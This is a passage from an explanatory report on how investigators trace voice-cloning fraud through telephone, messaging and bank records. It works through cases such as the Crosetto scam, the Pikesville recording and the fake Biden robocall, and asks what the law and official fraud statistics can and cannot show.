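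Seth notes that India amended its IT Rules in 2026 to strengthen labelling and traceability. Since 20 February, online services that let people create synthetic content have had to label it and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier. A fraudster in Kolkata who ran XTTS on his own laptop would not be using such a service, so his call would carry no identifier for police to trace.

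## Telephone records and the movement of money

A criminal who leaves no record with a voice-cloning company still has to reach the victim and collect the money. Police can follow the telephone and bank records of both steps without knowing whether the voice was synthetic.

### What the displayed number proves

The number on the victim's screen comes from the caller's side. When someone makes an internet call, their software sends a setup message with a field for the calling number, and some providers let customers enter any number. The other companies on the route generally pass it along unchanged. Honest callers use this feature too, for example when a business shows its main number instead of a single desk's number. If a fraudster enters a daughter's number, her mother's phone will show the daughter's name from its contact list.

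The United States requires telephone companies to authenticate calls on their internet-based networks with a system called STIR/SHAKEN. The company that puts the call onto the network adds its name, the calling number, a digital signature and a grade known as an attestation. The victim's company then checks the signature. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, describes three grades in the FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026):

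| Grade | Does the signing company know its customer? | Has it verified the customer's link to the number? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No |
| C | No, for example because the call came from abroad | No |

None of the grades covers the voice or the purpose of the call. If a fraudster rents a number under a false name and calls from it without disguising the number, the call may receive an A.

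Companies also give A grades to falsified numbers, as one did for the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire. The FCC cites an American Bankers Association analysis of 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half of the calls had an A or a B. Resale is part of the problem, because the company that signs a call may know the reseller but not the caller. In May 2026 the FCC proposed that the company directly serving the caller choose the grade.

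Many calls reach the victim's phone company without a signature, so a missing signature is very weak evidence of fraud. *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from January 2026* (TransNexus, 2026) reports that 44.9% of calls arrived signed that month. TransNexus, which sells call-authentication software, believes that older parts of the telephone network strip the signatures out. TNS (2026), a call-analytics company, reports that about 85% of traffic between carriers is signed for the seven largest American carriers and about 20% for the rest.

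For police, the most useful part of a signature is the name of the company that signed the call, which may let them skip several steps in tracing it. But the name can also mislead police. In 65% of traces in 2025, the company where the call started had signed it, according to TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025*. In some of the other traces, the signing company had not carried the call.

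### Tracing a call from company to company

A false number does not prevent a traceback, because the companies' logs still show the call's route. In the United States the Industry Traceback Group, led by the trade association USTelecom, coordinates this work under FCC rules. Suppose a man in Ohio answers a call at 2:07 p.m. that displays his son's number. The trace would go roughly as follows:

1. Police, or another approved source such as a bank, send the group both numbers, the date and time, and a description of the call.
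2. The group checks that there is evidence of fraud and contacts the man's telephone company.
3. That company finds the call in its logs and names the company that delivered it.
4. Each earlier company answers the same question through a shared online portal.
5. The calling provider at the start of the route identifies the customer whose account made the call.

Detectives should take the time of the call from the phone's call history, not from the victim's memory. The man's phone company may have handled thousands of calls that minute, and the next company needs enough detail to find the same call.

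Investigators once needed a separate subpoena for each phone company. Since January 2024, FCC rules have given each company 24 hours to respond to a traceback request. The Industry Traceback Group (2025) reports an average of 4.9 handovers per trace in 2024, so a typical trace could take about five days if every company took the full 24 hours. Its director told a Senate committee that the group often finds the caller within hours, whereas law enforcement used to need months (*Prepared Testimony of Joshua M. Bercu*, 2025).

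The group built its system mainly for robocalls, which play a recording to large numbers of people, but it increasingly traces live calls aimed at one victim:

| Industry Traceback Group | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Traces of suspected illegal robocalls | 3,737 | 3,606 |
| Traces of live scam calls | 607 | 1,408 |
| Companies that failed to answer at least three requests | 94 | 77 |
| Completed traces after which the provider warned or cut off the caller | 84% | 69% |
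| Subpoenas and similar demands received | 198 | 330 |

More than 800 of the 5,014 traces in 2024 began with a referral from law enforcement. Police who ask for a trace should find out what the calling provider will do with the result, because if the provider warns its customer, a suspect could destroy evidence.

### Where the trail stops

Calls from abroad enter the American network through a gateway provider, the first US company to receive them. The FCC (2022) requires gateways to sign foreign calls that arrive unsigned, which helps investigators find the gateway. To trace a call further back, investigators depend on foreign companies that may have no duty to answer. The FCC (2025) told Congress that both foreign and domestic robocallers use foreign internet-calling providers, many of which have few staff, rented servers and virtual offices.

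About half of the group's traces ended abroad in 2020, compared with fewer than 10% in 2025, according to TransNexus. The real decline may be smaller, because the figures rely on where providers say they are based. Bercu describes foreign operators who register American shell companies or impersonate real telephone companies. In an average month of 2025, the group's traces included more than 30 providers it had not seen before, and most of them claimed to be American.

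Older networks make tracing slower, but if a signature is lost along the way, investigators can still work back through the companies' logs one at a time.

A SIM box is harder to deal with. Many of them together are called a SIM farm. Each box holds many mobile SIM cards and makes calls that arrive over the internet look like local mobile calls. The trace then ends at a SIM card, often a prepaid one registered under a false name or no name. The mobile company can usually tell which masts the SIM used, which gives police a rough location. Bercu points out that someone has to be there to run the equipment, so American police may be able to arrest that person even if the callers are overseas. The group traced 800 calls to suspected SIM boxes as part of a project to locate them.

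A trace can also end at an innocent customer. In about 7% of completed traces in 2024, the provider said that a criminal had broken into a customer's account or system to make the calls. This claim may be true or an excuse, and login records can help police decide which. For example, a break-in is more likely if an account that normally connects from an office in Dallas connected from another country an hour before the call.

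Some companies fail to cooperate. In December 2025 the FCC ordered SK Teleco to answer 16 traceback requests, according to an FCC (2026) order from April. In June, six months after the first notice, the FCC (2026) told American companies to block SK Teleco's calls. Blocking protects future victims, but it doesn't identify the people who made the calls. The Industry Traceback Group also reports that more companies are claiming they cannot find a traced call in their logs.

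### Calls through a messaging application

WhatsApp and Signal calls do not pass between telephone companies, so a telephone traceback cannot follow them. Police have to start with the account that called. They need its phone number or username exactly as it appears in the application, because a user can choose any display name and photograph.

The operator of a messaging app may be able to supply the registered phone number, the dates the account was opened and last connected and, for some services, its recent IP addresses and device type. Signal keeps very little of this and has responded to American subpoenas with only the dates an account was created and last connected.

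Police can trace the registered number to a telephone company, but often not to the caller. The account holder needs the number only to receive a verification code, and criminals can rent one for a few minutes to do this. A network address is usually a better lead, unless the caller hid it with a virtual private network (VPN), which replaces it with the address of a rented server. Police then have to ask the VPN company for the original address, but the company may have kept no logs.

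### Following the payment

The victim's bank knows which account received a transfer. The receiving bank should have the account holder's name and identity documents, the phone number on file, and a log of the devices that used the account. This first account is often a mule account. Some mules knowingly rent out their accounts for a fee. Others believe they are processing payments for an employer, and some know nothing about the account because a criminal opened it with their stolen documents.

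The money seldom stays in the first mule's account. Suppose €10,000 arrives at 10:00. By 10:20, the person controlling the account has sent €4,000 to a second mule, sent €4,000 to a cryptocurrency exchange and withdrawn €2,000 from a cash machine. If the bank freezes the account at 10:30, none of the money is left. Police now need records from the second mule's bank and the exchange, and the cash machine's camera may have the only picture of the person who took the €2,000.

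Some fraudsters avoid the banking system and send a courier to collect cash from the victim's home. Investigators may be able to identify the courier from a doorbell camera, a taxi booking or the courier's phone. The courier may be a full member of the group, or a driver who thinks the envelope contains documents.

Cryptocurrency transfers are easier to follow than cash because most of them appear on a public ledger, though it lists addresses rather than names. Investigators follow the money from address to address until it reaches an exchange that checks its customers' identities, then ask the exchange who owns the account. Criminals make this harder by using mixers, which pool many people's coins, or by moving money between currencies. The companies behind some dollar-linked tokens can freeze them at a particular address, but nobody can do this with Bitcoin.

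### Recall and freezing

A victim's bank can request a recall, which asks the receiving bank to return a transfer. The receiving bank may refuse to return money it has already credited unless its customer agrees or it receives a legal order. A freeze stops the money from moving while the banks or a court decide who should have it. Neither works well once the money has left the receiving account, so victims should contact their bank before they try to find out how the caller cloned the voice. Victims in India can also call 1930, a national helpline that alerts the banks involved.

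The law firm BakerHostetler's *2026 Data Security Incident Response Report* (2026) lists "The Window Closes Fast" among its key findings and stresses quick coordination with banks and law enforcement. An FBI team asks banks to hold stolen transfers. The bureau said in its annual report for 2024 that banks had held about $562 million, or 66% of the money at stake in the cases the team took on.

A typical victim's chance of getting the money back is probably lower than two in three. Americans reported losses of about $16.6 billion to the FBI that year, and the holds covered only about 3% of that. The team can act only when there is a transfer to stop, which excludes many losses that victims report late or that involve other kinds of payment. Money on hold also still has to be returned to the victim.

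### The Crosetto fraud

In early February 2025, fraudsters used a clone of the voice of Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, to ask wealthy business owners for money. They said they needed it to free journalists kidnapped in the Middle East (D'Alessandro, 2025, *Scammers clone Italian defence minister's voice with AI in ransom scheme*), but no such kidnapping had taken place. Other callers posed as Crosetto's staff and as a general, according to the Italian news agency LaPresse (2025).

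Massimo Moratti, an oil businessman and former president of the football club Inter Milan, made two transfers to a Dutch account, each for just over €470,000 according to L'Unione Sarda's *Fraud in the name of Minister Crosetto*. StratNews Global reports that he expected the Bank of Italy to pay him back. The families behind the supermarket chain Esselunga, the arms maker Beretta and a pharmaceutical group also filed criminal complaints. Of the four complainants, only Moratti had paid, according to ANSA's *Esselunga join Moratti, Minervini, Beretta in Crosetto case* (2025).

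Moratti went to the authorities the same week he paid. Officials at first thought the money would be hard to recover, but on 12 February they announced that they had found nearly €1 million in the Netherlands and frozen it. L'Unione Sarda described the money as recovered, while Crosetto said only that it had been traced and "completely frozen". The reports don't explain why the fraudsters left the money in the account for days, or say whether Moratti has since received it.

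Investigators quickly identified two people through the account. On 13 February, Milan prosecutors said that two foreign citizens were under investigation, according to ANSA's *Two probed over Crosetto fraud case* (2025). The next day ANSA (2025) reported that both were Dutch nationals with criminal records, and that investigators had found the money in their accounts in the Netherlands. Prosecutors were also considering an organised-crime charge. There seems to be no public report that they have since charged either man.

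Investigators found the money without first having to establish that a program had cloned Crosetto's voice, let alone which one. But a link to the bank account is not evidence that either man made the calls or produced the voice. They could have organised the fraud, knowingly lent their accounts to someone else, or had no idea where the money came from.

### Whom each record identifies

Each company can identify its own customer or a piece of equipment, but this may not identify the organiser of the fraud. The same is true of an account with a voice-cloning company.

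| Record | Whom or what it identifies | Who may really be responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Calling account | The subscriber | Someone who broke into the account or registered it with a stolen card |
| Mobile network record | A SIM card, a device and a rough location | A caller abroad who reached a SIM box over the internet |
| Messaging account | A registered number and perhaps a network address | Someone who rented the number to open the account |
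| Bank account | The account holder | The person who recruited the mule or stole the identity |
| Camera footage of a cash collection | The courier | The person who sent the courier |
| Cryptocurrency exchange account | The customer whose identity the exchange checked | Someone who bought or borrowed the account |

Calling and bank records are more useful when police compare them. If the same network address was used to log into both the calling account and the mule's bank account within the same hour, the person using that connection was probably involved in both the call and the payment. The inference is much weaker if the address belongs to a VPN that thousands of people share.

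Investigators can also look for the organiser through the people these records identify. A courier's phone may contain the next victim's address and messages from whoever sent the courier. A mule who lent an account in good faith may still have the recruiter's number. Police may lose a cooperative witness if they treat every account holder as the organiser.

### What a seized device can add

A computer or phone may connect the voice, the call and the money. If police search a suspect's laptop, the most valuable finds would be:

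- a sample of the imitated person's voice, and when it was saved
- a cloning program, with the text typed into it or the audio it produced
- a login for the calling account, or software that sets a false number
- messages to mules or couriers about this victim
- the keys to a cryptocurrency wallet that received the money

A finished audio file with the same words as the victim's voicemail would be especially strong evidence. Its hash will almost certainly not match the voicemail's, because the telephone system compressed the sound again, so an examiner would need to compare the timing and wording of the two recordings. If the program varies its output at random, a close match in the timing of every word would be hard to explain unless one recording came from the other. If nobody recorded the call, police can only compare the file with the victim's account of what the caller said.

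Investigators still have to tie the device to a person. Several people may use one laptop in a call centre, and a criminal can control someone else's computer remotely. Examiners can check whether the suspect was logged into personal email or a bank account shortly before and after the program ran. They should also look for remote-access software, which a defence lawyer will probably ask about.

Police often get to a suspect's device late, because they may first need telephone or bank records to find out whose home to search. By then the suspect may have deleted the files or replaced the phone. Police may recover nothing from a locked, encrypted device, and a computer used only to connect to a rented server may contain little apart from a login. Police would then have to ask the company that owns the server for its data.

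### Retention and requests between countries

How long records are kept depends on the type of record and the country. American telephone companies must keep billing records of toll calls for 18 months, and India requires its operators to keep call records for at least two years. The European Union has had no common retention period for telephone data since its highest court struck down the old rules in 2014, so the period varies by country. Banks in the EU and the United States generally have to keep customer and transaction records for at least five years. A shop or cash machine may overwrite its camera footage within weeks, so police should request it first, even if the bank statement looks more important.

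Under the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, police can also ask another member country to have computer data preserved before they send a full legal request. The treaty requires each member to have a contact point available at all hours.

How quickly investigators can freeze money abroad depends partly on which country it is in. Italy and the Netherlands are both in the EU, where a court or prosecutor can send a freezing order directly to another member state. If the order is marked urgent, the receiving authority should decide within 48 hours whether to recognise it and take steps to carry it out within another 48. LaPresse reports that Milan prosecutors blocked Moratti's money using tools of international judicial cooperation, but doesn't specify which ones. If the money had moved on to a country outside the EU, they might have needed a much slower request under a mutual legal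 assistance treaty.

Since August 2026, authorities in most EU countries have also been able to order a telephone, messaging or hosting company in another member state to produce data within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. The law does not cover banks, so in a case like Moratti's, Italian police could use it to get records of a foreign messaging account but would need a separate procedure to get statements for the Dutch bank account.

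## Investigations that named a suspect and investigations that did not

News reports of cloned-voice cases tend to merge the finding that a program produced the voice with the finding that a particular person was behind it. In several well-known cases, nobody seems to have examined a recording, and the claim that AI was used came from the victim, an insurer or a police officer giving an opinion.

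### The New York indictment

On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three men, Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), police had arrested Soall and Hazan in Spain in June and August, and Sheetrit in the United Kingdom in September. US requests to extradite them were still pending. No court has yet tested the allegations.

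Prosecutors describe a scheme that ran from July 2024 to February 2026, according to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026). Someone posing as a company's chief executive asked an employee for help with a confidential deal, and used AI to imitate the executive's voice or image on calls. He then referred the employee to another impostor, who posed as a lawyer at a large international firm, and the employee wired a large sum to an account that the group controlled. *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) reports that an employee of a New York investment firm authorised a $2.85 million transfer this way in October 2024, but the firm's operations department stopped it at the last moment.

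Prosecutors put the total loss at more than $129 million but have itemised losses for only six victims, among them two hospital systems and a pet food company. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) puts the sum of those six losses at about $31.9 million, which leaves about three-quarters of the total without a public breakdown.

The published evidence against the men is mostly about impersonating lawyers and laundering money. Prosecutors allege that Soall mainly played British lawyers and kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call", with lines meant to stop employees from discussing the deal with colleagues. They accuse Hazan and Sheetrit of laundering the proceeds, which passed through accounts in nine countries and then into cryptocurrency. Hazan allegedly boasted of laundering more than $400 million in three years. That is far more than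 this scheme took, and the boast, if he made it, does not by itself tie him to any of these victims.

Much less is public about the voices. The Justice Department calls the technology "super intelligence" and does not name a program. Nobody has said publicly whether any company recorded the calls or whether an expert examined a recording. Prosecutors may well have recordings, seized computers or a cooperating witness that they haven't disclosed.

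A voice clone would have been most useful for imitating the chief executive, whose voice the employee might know. Soall could have played the lawyer in his own voice if the employee had never spoken to the lawyer, although prosecutors allege that the group also used the technology to imitate lawyers. If a company recorded a call in which Soall used his own voice, an examiner could compare the recording with his natural speech. That might identify him as a participant without any evidence about the cloned executive.

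### The Pikesville recording

Two other investigations that named a suspect did not involve financial fraud. The first began on 17 January 2024, when a clip spread on social media in which Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School in Maryland, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. Eiswert told detectives the same day that he had never made them and believed someone had used AI. He also named a suspect, the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, with whom he had discussed not renewing his contract. *‘Life will never be the same’* (Segelbaum and Griffin, 2025) describes the evidence that prosecutors later read out in court.

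This time, two experts examined the recording. Catalin Grigoras, who directs the National Center for Media Forensics in Denver, found traces of AI-generated content and concluded that someone had later edited the clip and added background noise to make it more realistic. A second analyst, from the University of California, Berkeley, also concluded that the recording was not authentic, according to Nottingham MD's *BCPS athletic director charged after using AI* (2024). The second finding, as police described it, is weaker evidence of AI use, because a recording spliced together from Eiswert's real words would also be inauthentic. The police announcement gave no error rate for either method.

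Neither analyst's finding pointed to Darien, but police linked him to the Gmail account that sent the clip to two teachers about half an hour before it appeared on social media. According to charging documents that news organisations reported in April 2024, the account had his number as a recovery phone number, and the school's network logs showed that he had looked for AI tools. The phone number is good evidence, but the searches are weak evidence because plenty of school employees were trying out AI tools that winter.

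Police arrested Darien on 25 April 2024, 99 days after the clip appeared. They had a warrant for his phone but needed nine months to get into it, so they charged him without its contents. The phone held the best evidence in the case. Darien had searched for "AI Voice Cloning", opened an account on a cloning website, paid for a subscription and uploaded audio of a private conversation with Eiswert from 2023. Very few people could have had a recording of a private talk in the principal's office, whereas thousands can download a principal's speech from a school's website. The upload therefore supported the conclusions that the voice was a clone and that Darien had made it.

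Prosecutors originally charged Darien with theft, stalking, disrupting school operations and retaliating against a witness. In April 2025 he entered an Alford plea, which meant he accepted that prosecutors could prove their case but did not admit guilt. The plea covered a single misdemeanour, Newsday reported, and the judge sentenced him to four months in jail for disturbing school operations. There was no trial, so the defence never cross-examined the analysts before a jury. Darien has since pleaded guilty to sexually exploiting a child in a separate federal case, and his sentencing is set for 10 November 2026, according to The Banner.

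### The New Hampshire robocall

The second case without a financial motive is the fake Biden call of January 2024, which told New Hampshire Democrats to "save" their votes for November. The evidence is unusually complete because the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) reproduces much of the correspondence.

The White House denied that Biden had recorded the message. Pindrop, the detection company, analysed the audio and concluded that ElevenLabs' text-to-speech software had generated it. In February a street magician from New Orleans said publicly that he had made the recording with ElevenLabs. His account agreed with Pindrop's result, a check that investigators rarely get to make when they trace a recording to its source. The cloned voice spoke all of the message except the last sentence, which the telemarketing company that placed the calls had added to tell people which number to ring to be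 taken off the list.

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, was behind the calls. The traceback led to Lingo Telecom, the first provider to carry some of them. Lingo named Life Corporation as its customer, and Life named Voice Broadcasting, a telemarketing company under the same ownership. Kramer was Voice Broadcasting's client. The FCC cites Life's subpoena response of 7 February for the link to Kramer, so investigators apparently had his name 16 days before the magician went public. Kramer had told the magician that nobody could trace the call because it displayed a false number.

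The correspondence shows how quickly it all happened:

- At 8:57 a.m. on Saturday 20 January, Kramer emailed the magician a script.
- By 10:13 a.m. the magician had sent back two versions of the recording. Kramer's father paid him $150.
- Over that day and the next, Kramer sent Voice Broadcasting the recording, a list of voters and the number to display, which belonged to the family of a prominent local Democrat.
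- By 7:12 p.m. on Sunday, the company had placed 9,581 calls.

An account with the cloning company would, on its own, have led investigators to the magician, who according to Kramer did not know how Kramer meant to use the recording. The payment alone would have led them to Kramer's father. They needed the telephone companies' customer records and the emails to establish who had planned the calls. Three days after the magician spoke out, Kramer admitted that he had planned them.

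In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million, which was $1,000 for each of 3,000 calls it had verified, doubled because the offence was serious. Lingo agreed to pay $1 million. Kramer said he would not pay, and Insurance Journal (2025) reported in December 2025 that he still refused. By then a judge in a civil case had also ordered him to pay $7,500 to each voter who had sued and banned him from doing the same thing nationwide.

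In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of 11 state counts of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate (NHPR, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, 2025). Kramer had admitted creating the calls, so audio forensics played no part in the verdict. His lawyers argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the national party had not sanctioned the primary, which made it a straw poll. They also argued that he had not impersonated a candidate, since the message never gave Biden's name and Biden had not declared himself a candidate in that primary. Ramer (2025), in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, writes that the jurors "apparently agreed". The evidence of synthesis and of who was responsible was better than in any other case here, but the criminal case still failed on the wording of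 the law.

### What prosecutors have to prove

Most of the charges in these cases do not require proof that a voice was synthetic. For wire fraud, the main American charge for telephone fraud, prosecutors must show that the defendant knowingly took part in a scheme to obtain money or property by lying about something important, and that someone used an interstate or international communication, such as a call or a bank transfer, to carry it out. A person who imitates a chief executive with his own voice is as guilty as one who uses software. The scheme need not succeed, so the blocked $2.85 million transfer could also support a charge.

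The New York defendants each face seven counts: one of wire fraud, one of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, two of aggravated identity theft, two of money laundering and one of conspiracy to launder money. The identity theft counts concern the misuse of a real person's identity during another serious crime. Federal law lists a "voice print" as a means of identifying a person, but a name is enough, and a caller who says he is the chief executive has used the executive's name. For laundering, a defendant must know that the money came from some kind of crime but not how anyone tricked the victim, so a jury could convict on those counts without deciding anything about a voice.

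| Charge or violation | What the authorities must prove about the voice |
|---|---|
| Wire fraud (US) | Nothing in particular. The lie can take any form |
| Aggravated identity theft (US) | Nothing, if the caller used a real person's name |
| Money laundering (US) | Nothing |
| Fraud by false representation (England and Wales) | Nothing in particular. The representation must be false and dishonest |
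| False caller ID (US) | Nothing. The displayed number must be misleading and the intent harmful |
| Illegal robocall (US) | That it was artificial or prerecorded |
| Offences that specifically cover deepfakes (some US states) | That someone generated or altered it digitally |

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for the false caller ID number. The agency states that this violation does not depend on the content of the call, though a cloned voice can help to show that the caller meant to deceive. Its robocall rules, by contrast, restrict calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", and in February 2024 it confirmed that a cloned voice counts as artificial. Even under these rules, the use of a synthetic voice would seldom determine whether they apply, because a recording of a human mimic is also prerecorded, but it would matter if a program spoke live.

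Some newer state laws apply only to synthetic material. New Hampshire has made it a felony to use a deepfake to cause someone financial or reputational harm, and Pennsylvania created an offence of digital forgery in 2025. A defendant under such a law can argue that a person, rather than a program, imitated the voice, and the prosecutor then needs an expert whose method the court will accept. A prosecutor who has bank records but no recording has good reason to charge ordinary fraud or theft instead.

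Evidence that a voice was synthetic can still affect the sentence after a conviction for ordinary fraud. Federal sentencing guidelines recommend a longer sentence for a fraud that used sophisticated means, and a judge might decide that voice cloning qualifies. The prosecutor would only have to persuade the judge that the voice was more likely than not a clone.

### Cases with no known organiser

In the earliest well-known case, the chief executive of a British energy company took a call in March 2019 from someone who sounded like the head of its German parent company. He sent €220,000 to a supposed supplier in Hungary, and the money moved on to Mexico and elsewhere. The caller rang again to say the parent company had reimbursed the money, then a third time to ask for another payment. By then the executive had noticed that no refund had arrived and that the call came from an Austrian number,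 and he did not pay.

The Wall Street Journal reported the fraud that August, citing a fraud expert at Euler Hermes, the company's insurer. The expert believed the criminals had used commercial voice software. The evidence was that the executive had recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice. A human mimic could have reproduced both, and in Tang and Groh's experiment, whether a listener recognised a voice barely helped distinguish clones from the real person. Nobody has publicly described a recording of the calls or an examination of one. Investigators had no suspects when the story appeared, and no arrest seems to have been reported since.

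The engineering company Arup lost far more in January 2024. An employee in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain, and suspected phishing. He changed his mind after a video conference in which he saw and heard people he took for the finance chief and other colleagues. He then made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts, totalling HK$200 million, or about US$25 million.

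Hong Kong police said the following month that they believed the fraudsters had downloaded videos of the people they impersonated and used AI to add fake voices. The people on screen gave the employee instructions and hardly interacted with him, which fits that explanation. It would also be hard for human impostors to pass for several familiar colleagues on video, so fabrication is much easier to accept here than in the 2019 case. But police have not published any technical examination. The five accounts gave investigators an obvious starting point, but there seems to be no public report that they have caught whoever organised the fraud.

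In July 2025, Sharon Brightwell, who lives near Tampa, Florida, received a call from a woman who sounded like her daughter, sobbing that she had injured a pregnant woman in a car crash. A man who claimed to be a lawyer asked for $15,000 in bail, and Brightwell handed the cash to a courier. When the callers then asked for $30,000 more, her family reached the real daughter. Brightwell said she knew her daughter's cry, and the family believes the criminals cloned the voice from videos on social media.

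That belief may be right, but sobbing hides much of what distinguishes one woman's voice from another's, and frauds like this one worked long before cloning. In March 2025 prosecutors in Vermont charged 25 Canadians over calls that allegedly took more than $21 million from older Americans. Those callers also posed as relatives in trouble after a car crash and sent collectors to the victims' homes. The prosecutors' announcement did not mention voice cloning. In Brightwell's case there is no known recording of the call, and the sheriff's office that took up the case has not publicly named a suspect.

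The most recent case at least left some audio, a voicemail that a resident of Osceola County, Florida, received in October 2026. It was in the voice of Steve Moser of the county sheriff's office and was part of a scam about fake arrest warrants. In *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice*, Cole (2026) calls Moser the sheriff, but she also quotes Sheriff Chris Blackmon and links to a local report about a captain. Blackmon said that the scammers had cloned Moser's voice and used his picture. Lindsay (2026), in *AI scammers clone deputies’ voices to demand money from Osceola County residents*, also attributes the claim of cloning to the sheriff's office.

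Blackmon presumably knows his colleague's voice well, and Moser can say whether he left the message, so their accounts are good evidence of impersonation. They don't establish whether the voice came from a program or a human mimic, and Cole reports no expert examination and no suspect. Because the message was a voicemail, an examiner could still test it, along with genuine recordings of Moser sent through the same voicemail system.

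| Case | Did an expert examine a recording? | Basis for calling the voice synthetic | What pointed to a person | Latest known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York indictment | Not publicly known | Prosecutors' allegation | Script, alleged boasts, movement of money | Three arrests, extradition pending in early November 2026 |
| Pikesville | Yes, two did | Expert findings, then the cloning account | Gmail account, phone, cloning account | Alford plea, four months in jail |
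| New Hampshire | Yes, Pindrop did | Pindrop's analysis, the magician's account | Traceback, emails, payment | State acquittal, civil judgment, federal fine unpaid in December 2025 |
| Energy company, 2019 | None reported | Insurer's belief | Nothing made public | No known suspect |
| Arup | None reported | Police belief, the employee's account | Five receiving accounts | No organiser known |
| Brightwell | None reported | Recognition by the victim, the family's belief | A courier | No known arrest |
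| Osceola County | None reported | Sheriff's statement | Nothing made public | No known suspect |

In the two cases with a published expert finding, the recording had spread widely and become a public scandal. A private victim of telephone fraud gets much less attention and usually has no recording for an expert to examine.

### What the official counts measure

The FBI's report on 2025 is the first with a category for AI-related fraud. Distress scams, the kind closest to Brightwell's experience, account for about $5 million of the losses in that category, or less than 1%.

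That figure covers only one kind of voice fraud. The six companies that prosecutors listed in New York allegedly lost more than six times as much, though over a longer period and not all in the United States. Cole mentions a February 2026 fraud in which criminals imitated a law firm's managing partner and a private bank transferred $108 million. A company that reports such a loss may describe it only as a fraudulent payment instruction, and the FBI could then count the loss without recording that AI was involved.

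The FBI publishes figures on the frauds that victims report, but not on how many are solved. Its national clearance rates, the share of crimes for which police arrest someone or otherwise close the case, have traditionally covered crimes like murder and burglary and not fraud. In England and Wales, 4,816 frauds led to a charge or summons in the year to March 2022, according to the National Audit Office. That was roughly 0.5% of the approximately 936,000 frauds that police recorded that year, and about 0.1% of the 4.5 million that the national crime survey estimated, including unreported ones. These rates are approximate, since many of the charges concerned frauds from earlier years.

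Japan's figures look far better but are hard to compare with charge rates for all fraud. Its National Police Agency keeps separate statistics on "special fraud", in which criminals deceive people by telephone or similar means without meeting them, often by posing as a relative. In 2023 police recorded 19,038 cases and cleared 7,212, or 38%. A clearance generally means that police have identified a suspect and passed the case to prosecutors, which is an easier standard to meet than a charge. Many of the criminals also send someone to collect cash or bank cards, and arresting one collector can clear many cases.

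Only about 2% of the people Japanese police arrested for special fraud in 2023 were central members of a group, while roughly three-quarters were collectors, people who withdrew the money, or their lookouts. A cleared case therefore often leaves the organiser free. The same would be true if Florida police found only the courier who took Brightwell's $15,000.

Neither country seems to publish a separate rate for cloned-voice fraud. To calculate one, police would first have to establish which frauds used a cloned voice.

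### Who decides that a fraud involved AI

The victim is usually the first to judge the voice on a call. In July 2026 a resident of Boone County, Missouri, reported a call that displayed their daughter's name and number. A voice that sounded like the daughter's said she had been kidnapped at gunpoint, and then another voice demanded money. In *Boone County Sheriff's Office warns residents after AI swatting call*, Patton (2026) presents the sheriff's warning as one about AI. The displayed number is not evidence that the voice was cloned, and "swatting" is a doubtful term for the call because it normally means a false emergency report that sends armed police to someone's home.

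Others apply the label more cautiously. Cole notes similar scams in Georgia and Pennsylvania that same October, but the reports of those said only that the scammers sometimes sounded like local officers and did not mention cloning. An official who counts AI frauds from such reports would include Osceola County and leave out the other two, although the callers may have used synthetic voices in all three places or in none.

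People also have reasons to prefer voice cloning as an explanation. Losing money to advanced technology may be less embarrassing than losing it to a stranger who sobbed convincingly, and a warning about AI gets a sheriff's office more attention than another warning about fake warrants. Such stories also help insurers and detection companies promote their products. These motives don't make any particular claim false, but they do mean that the number of claims can rise because more people have heard of voice cloning, even if criminals use it no more than before.

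Counts of voice-cloning fraud miss cases in which victims don't notice the clone or never report the fraud. They can also miss cases in which investigators find evidence of cloning. Police may discover a cloning program on a suspect's laptop long after the victim filed a complaint that didn't mention cloning, and they may never correct the record. Prosecutors can also leave AI out of a wire fraud charge if they can prove the charge without it.

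A better count would separate frauds in which a victim or officer only suspected a voice clone from those with some evidence of one, such as an expert's finding, a cloning company's record or a program on a seized device. Only the Pikesville and New Hampshire cases above have published evidence of this kind, and neither was a fraud for money.

### Why solved cases are a poor guide to the rest

Police solve some kinds of case much more often than others, so solved cases can give a distorted picture. Suppose criminals commit 900 voice frauds against families and 100 against companies. Suppose also that police solve 1% of the family cases and 20% of the company cases, because companies lose more money, keep their emails and can afford lawyers to pursue the money abroad. Police would then solve 9 family cases and 20 company cases, so companies would be 69% of the victims in solved cases but only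 10% of all victims.

The suspect in Pikesville was easy to identify, unlike those in most family frauds. The victim named him on the first day, and the man had worked in the victim's building, had a grievance against him and had an old recording of his voice. Brightwell, by contrast, had probably never met anyone involved in the call except the courier. In New Hampshire, several government agencies worked on a call that had made national news within a day, and the organiser had given written instructions to an American company that had to answer subpoenas.

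The choice of generator may also skew the sample. The magician and Darien both used commercial services, and Darien paid for a subscription. Their accounts left records that a downloaded program would not have left, so police are less likely to find criminals who use downloaded programs. If most solved cases involve commercial services, criminals may prefer those services, or the services' customers may just be easier to catch.

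Both recordings were also made in advance, and many people then had copies. Neither case shows how to prove that a voice was synthetic when a fraudster spoke live through a voice converter to one frightened person and nobody recorded the call.
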